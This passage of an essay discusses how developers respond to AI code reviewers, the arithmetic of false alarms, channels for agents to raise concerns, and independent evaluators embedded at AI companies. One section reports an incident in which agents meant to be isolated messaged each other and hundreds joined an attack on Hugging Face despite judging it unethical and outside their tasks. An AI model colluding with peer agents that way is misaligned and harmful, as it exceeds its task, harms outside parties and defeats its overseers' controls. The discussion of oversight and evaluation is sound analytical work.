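Developers adopt a much smaller share of code review suggestions from AI agents than from people. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) compared the two across 300 GitHub projects, counting a suggestion as adopted if the final code moved closer to it and the change survived the merge. Developers adopted 16.6 per cent of 88,011 suggestions from AI agents and 56.5 per cent of 25,673 from people. The gap was nearly as wide for suggestions about defects (16.7 against 53.7 per cent), so fussier remarks about style from AI agents can't fully explain it.

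This measure leaves out developers who accept a warning but fix the problem in their own way. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 unadopted AI suggestions that had drawn a reply, and in 24 per cent of them the developer had applied a different fix. If those were typical of all unadopted suggestions, developers would have acted on about 37 per cent of the AI agents' suggestions, although the figure for human reviewers would presumably rise too. They also counted any later change that dealt with a reviewer's comment. By that measure, 24.5 per cent of AI reviews of human-written code led directly to a change, compared with 47.6 per cent of human reviews.

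Older tools did worse. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) studied tools that mostly ran on OpenAI models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation, so its figures are partly out of date. Developers addressed between 0.9 and 19.2 per cent of the AI comments, depending on the tool, compared with 60 per cent of human comments on the same projects in the same periods. Some of this neglect was justified. The most widely used tool attached its comments to the end of a file instead of the relevant line, and 40 per cent of them contained no specific suggestion.

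Developers were more likely to act on comments that were short, included code or came from a review they had requested. People may listen better to a newcomer whose opinion they have asked for, though they may ask only when they have time to make changes.

Two other studies report higher rates, but they counted different things and had no human reviewers for comparison. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) looked at replies to CodeRabbit, a popular AI reviewer. Developers accepted 36.4 per cent of the comments they replied to, rejected 56.3 per cent and discussed the rest with colleagues. Acceptance rose by about half a percentage point a month over the two years to September 2025. However, developers replied to only 9 per cent of CodeRabbit's comments, and those who didn't reply may have fixed the problem or never read the comment.

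In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) found that somebody had marked the comment thread as resolved in 72.9 per cent of cases for GitHub's Copilot, 67.2 per cent for Cursor and 54.8 per cent for OpenAI's Codex. But a person can mark a thread as resolved without changing anything, or fix the code and forget to mark the thread. The researchers read 470 unresolved threads, and in 114 of them a developer had accepted the comment.

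A resolved thread also doesn't prove that the hazard is gone. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) gives the example of a reviewer who notices that a program accepts −3 as a quantity, although it should accept only positive numbers. A programmer reformats the line, and the website marks the comment as outdated. A later change blocks negative numbers but still allows zero. Another change fixes the problem completely, but an edit to a different part of the program brings it back. From the first change on, anyone who relied on the comment's status would have believed that the program was safe.

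Alenezi tested this with artificial histories of small programs. A rule that treated outdated comments as settled was wrong in 72.9 per cent of the cases where the problem remained. The figure doesn't measure how often this happens in real projects, but the mechanism is plausible. Some resolved threads may be what the safety listening literature calls token listening.

### Why developers reject them

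The most common fault in rejected AI comments is that they are wrong. According to Lin and colleagues, 43 per cent of rejected CodeRabbit comments described a problem that didn't exist, 10 per cent were outside the scope of the change, and 5 per cent raised something the developers had already dealt with. In Zhong and colleagues' sample, 29 per cent of unadopted suggestions were incorrect, for example because they would have broken the program.

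In another 24 per cent of the CodeRabbit rejections, the developer knew that the code was not ideal and had chosen to write it that way. One developer, told that a function had no way to handle errors, replied that none was intended during the prototype phase. That is a good reason only if the prototype never reaches users. As the tool improved, the share of rejections of this kind grew and the share that involved invalid comments shrank. These developers were replying that they already knew, which is much the same answer that the experienced programmers in Evans's story gave to each appalled recruit.

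These classifications also depend on the developer's reply, and the developer was often defending their own code, so a comment they called a false positive may have been right. Measuring how often AI reviewers are wrong requires checking their comments against an independent standard.

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three sizes of Claude 5.5 as code reviewers. Each model reviewed 90 patches for the web framework Django at three levels of effort. All the patches had passed the usual tests, but stricter tests and a later check of the labels showed that 55 were wrong. Across all settings, the models rejected wrong patches in 205 of 495 reviews (41 per cent) and correct ones in 27 of 315 (9 per cent). More effort helped, but even the best setting accepted 45 per cent of the wrong patches.

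The models may have done somewhat better than this, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original bug report may not have required what the failing test checked. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, whose software uses AI reviewers in this way, so they had little reason to make the results look bad.

Developers could use past rejections to make an AI reviewer less annoying. Lin and colleagues trained small models to predict which comments developers would reject, and propose using such a model to remove those comments before anyone sees them. This would probably remove many false alarms. But the filter would also learn which real faults a team has decided to accept, and would remove comments about those too. This would socialize the reviewer into the team, and it would lose its value as an outsider. A safer filter would learn only from rejections that someone outside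 the team had checked.

### Why warnings lose credit

An AI reviewer can flag only a small share of sound changes and still be wrong most of the time. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 changes are hazardous. The reviewer catches 80 per cent of these, and it also flags 10 per cent of the sound ones. It then raises 16 correct warnings and 98 false alarms, so only 14 per cent of its 114 warnings are right. In general,

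share of warnings that are right = hb ÷ [hb + f(1 − b)],

where b is the share of changes that are hazardous, h is the share of hazards the reviewer catches and f is the share of sound changes it flags.

The share of warnings that are right depends heavily on b, the share of patches that are wrong. With the average rates from the Claude experiment, about half of the warnings would be right if one patch in six were wrong, roughly the proportion Shen and colleagues found among Django patches that had passed the usual tests. If only one patch in 50 were wrong, 9 per cent of the warnings would be right. A team that adopts an AI reviewer after an impressive trial on faulty code may therefore be disappointed by its results on ordinary work.

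When 14 per cent of warnings are right, more than one developer in five will get only false alarms in their first ten warnings. Vance's phone experiment suggests that a few weeks of harmless warnings can make people less cautious.

Most methods that raise the share of correct warnings also miss more hazards. The table applies four methods to the same 1,000 changes, using invented figures.

| Arrangement | Hazards caught (of 20) | Hazards missed | False alarms | Warnings that are right |
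|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reviewer | 16 | 4 | 98 | 14% |
| Same reviewer, stricter threshold | 10.6 | 9.4 | 19.6 | 35% |
| A second, independent reviewer must agree | 12.8 | 7.2 | 9.8 | 57% |
| Review only the riskiest quarter of changes | 12.8 | 7.2 | 23.4 | 35% |
| Background information removes half the false alarms | 16 | 4 | 49 | 25% |

With the reviewer's sensitivity unchanged (a d′ of about 2.1), the stricter threshold cuts the share of sound changes it flags from 10 to 2 per cent but makes it miss more than twice as many hazards. The calculation that favours requiring a second reviewer to agree assumes that the two make independent mistakes, but language models often make the same ones. If the second reviewer always repeated the first one's verdict, requiring its agreement would improve nothing.

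Reviewing only the riskiest quarter works in this example because that quarter contains 16 of the 20 hazards. A real team would have to know in advance where its hazards were, and people are bad at recognizing hazards that have come to seem normal. Background information is the only remedy in the table that doesn't cause more hazards to be missed, but somebody has to keep the records accurate, and they may include exceptions that nobody should have granted.

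A reviewer that misses more hazards can still be worthwhile if people take its warnings seriously. If developers have lost patience and look into only half of the original 114 warnings, chosen at random, they fix 8 hazards. If they look into all 30 warnings from the stricter reviewer, they fix between 10 and 11, even though that reviewer catches a third fewer hazards. This depends on developers responding to the improvement, and a team that has ignored a tool for months may not notice that it has become more reliable.

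Somebody also has to be available to read the warnings. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined merged pull requests from 224 organizations with AI projects. Human review generally became rarer as signs of AI automation increased, and human reviewers left fewer comments per line of code on every kind of change. The difference in review rates between AI and other changes disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for much of it. But if human attention is falling while the volume of code rises, each false alarm from a reviewer takes up a larger share of the time people have to read warnings.

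### When an agent has a concern about its own task

A code reviewer has an obvious place to put an objection, but an agent doing some other job may have to stop work and contact a person. In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged messages during a security test, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a joint report by Redwood Research and the AI evaluation organization METR, found that the agents realized the attack was unethical and outside their tasks. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on their shared message board during the attack quickly took part.

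So these agents noticed the problem and judged it correctly, but went along with the others anyway. Redwood Research attributes this to a belief that the group's work would be broadly useful and a general inclination to help their peers. Telling these agents to look harder for problems would have done little, because they had already recognized one.

The test had also given many of the agents impossible tasks by mistake, and many were confident that it had. OpenAI could have used reports of these faulty tasks to withdraw them. An agent has less reason to report that a task is impossible if it expects to fail unless it finds a solution. A developer could make such reports easier by letting an agent answer "this task appears to be impossible" and counting that answer as a success when it is true.

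A channel for more serious concerns would also need a rule for what the agent does while it waits for an answer. The safest rule is probably to stop the disputed part of the work, because the whistleblowing experiments suggest that an agent acting on its own judgement may be wrong.

The channel would also produce false alarms. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July test. If 20,000 agents each had a 1 per cent chance of raising a mistaken concern, the people responsible would receive about 200 false alarms. They would need to group duplicates and check the most serious claims first. A developer could also publish how many concerns its agents raised, how many were right and what it did about them. Without that information, outsiders couldn't tell whether the channel worked or went unread.

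### Outside evaluators of AI developers

Staff at AI companies can also grow used to hazards, which is one argument for letting outsiders in. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly endorsed the idea. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that both companies have committed to it, but that the arrangement is voluntary.

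Anthropic has since gone further in public than OpenAI. On 15 October it announced that it had given six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

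Under the terms Anthropic announced, it cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and the company's practices. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the company can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the information. By contrast, SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

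The METR team is in an unusual position between an external reviewer and a new employee. Anthropic told its staff that, outside the restricted categories, they could share information with METR as they would with a colleague. This should help the evaluators find problems that a visitor would miss, especially bad practices that the company's written rules allow. But people who share an office with a team for months may pick up its habits, and Infobae notes that METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year. In Florida, inspectors who were new to a restaurant found extra violations, but most of that increase was gone by their second visit. Anthropic and METR might therefore benefit from bringing in some new evaluators at intervals and keeping others for their knowledge.

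Money could matter at least as much as familiarity, as it did for the factory auditors Short's group studied. Anthropic has also named the consultancy Accenture as an embedded evaluator and will pay for its work directly. Tom's Guide notes that the two companies already run a joint business group, and that some evaluators have signed an open letter opposing such ties. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the July investigation but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which METR valued at about $400,000.

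An evaluator that takes no fee can still depend on the company's goodwill. In a footnote to METR's edition of the July report, the investigators say they knew their work might discourage AI developers from inviting outsiders to examine future incidents. They say this affected some decisions about drafting, editing and what to leave out, but they stand by their conclusions. A new employee is in a similar position when she softens a criticism because she has to work with the same people next week. The investigators deserve credit for disclosing this pressure, because readers can then allow for it.

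OpenAI did respond to some of the investigators' criticism. They originally planned two days on its premises. After they questioned how OpenAI had assembled the data, it invited them back for two more days. When they noted that the records were still incomplete, it provided a fuller set during a third visit. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, but the investigators stated that, except where noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

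OpenAI's plans for permanent evaluators were less settled when CNBC reported on them in October. The company said it was finalizing contracts and would announce details within weeks. It had also just dismissed three employees who, it said, had broken its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak.

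The dismissals could make insiders less willing to talk, whoever is right about them. Outsiders depend on insiders to tell them where to look, as Cook did when he learned about the shuttle's seals from NASA's engineers. Employees who think they could lose their jobs for talking to an evaluator have a reason to stay silent, even if no rule forbids talking. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would reduce this risk but not remove it.

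The announced terms cover what METR may see and publish in much more detail than what Anthropic must do afterwards. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But METR is a nonprofit without a regulator's backing, and it can publish a finding and hope that customers, investors or officials react. The terms, as Reuters and Infobae describe them, don't require Anthropic to respond to a finding or fix what it describes, and CNBC reports that the industry hasn't yet settled whom evaluators will report to.

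A company could fill part of this gap by promising to reply publicly to each serious finding within a fixed time and to say what it will change or why it disagrees. Someone outside the criticized team should write the reply, which did not happen at Bristol.
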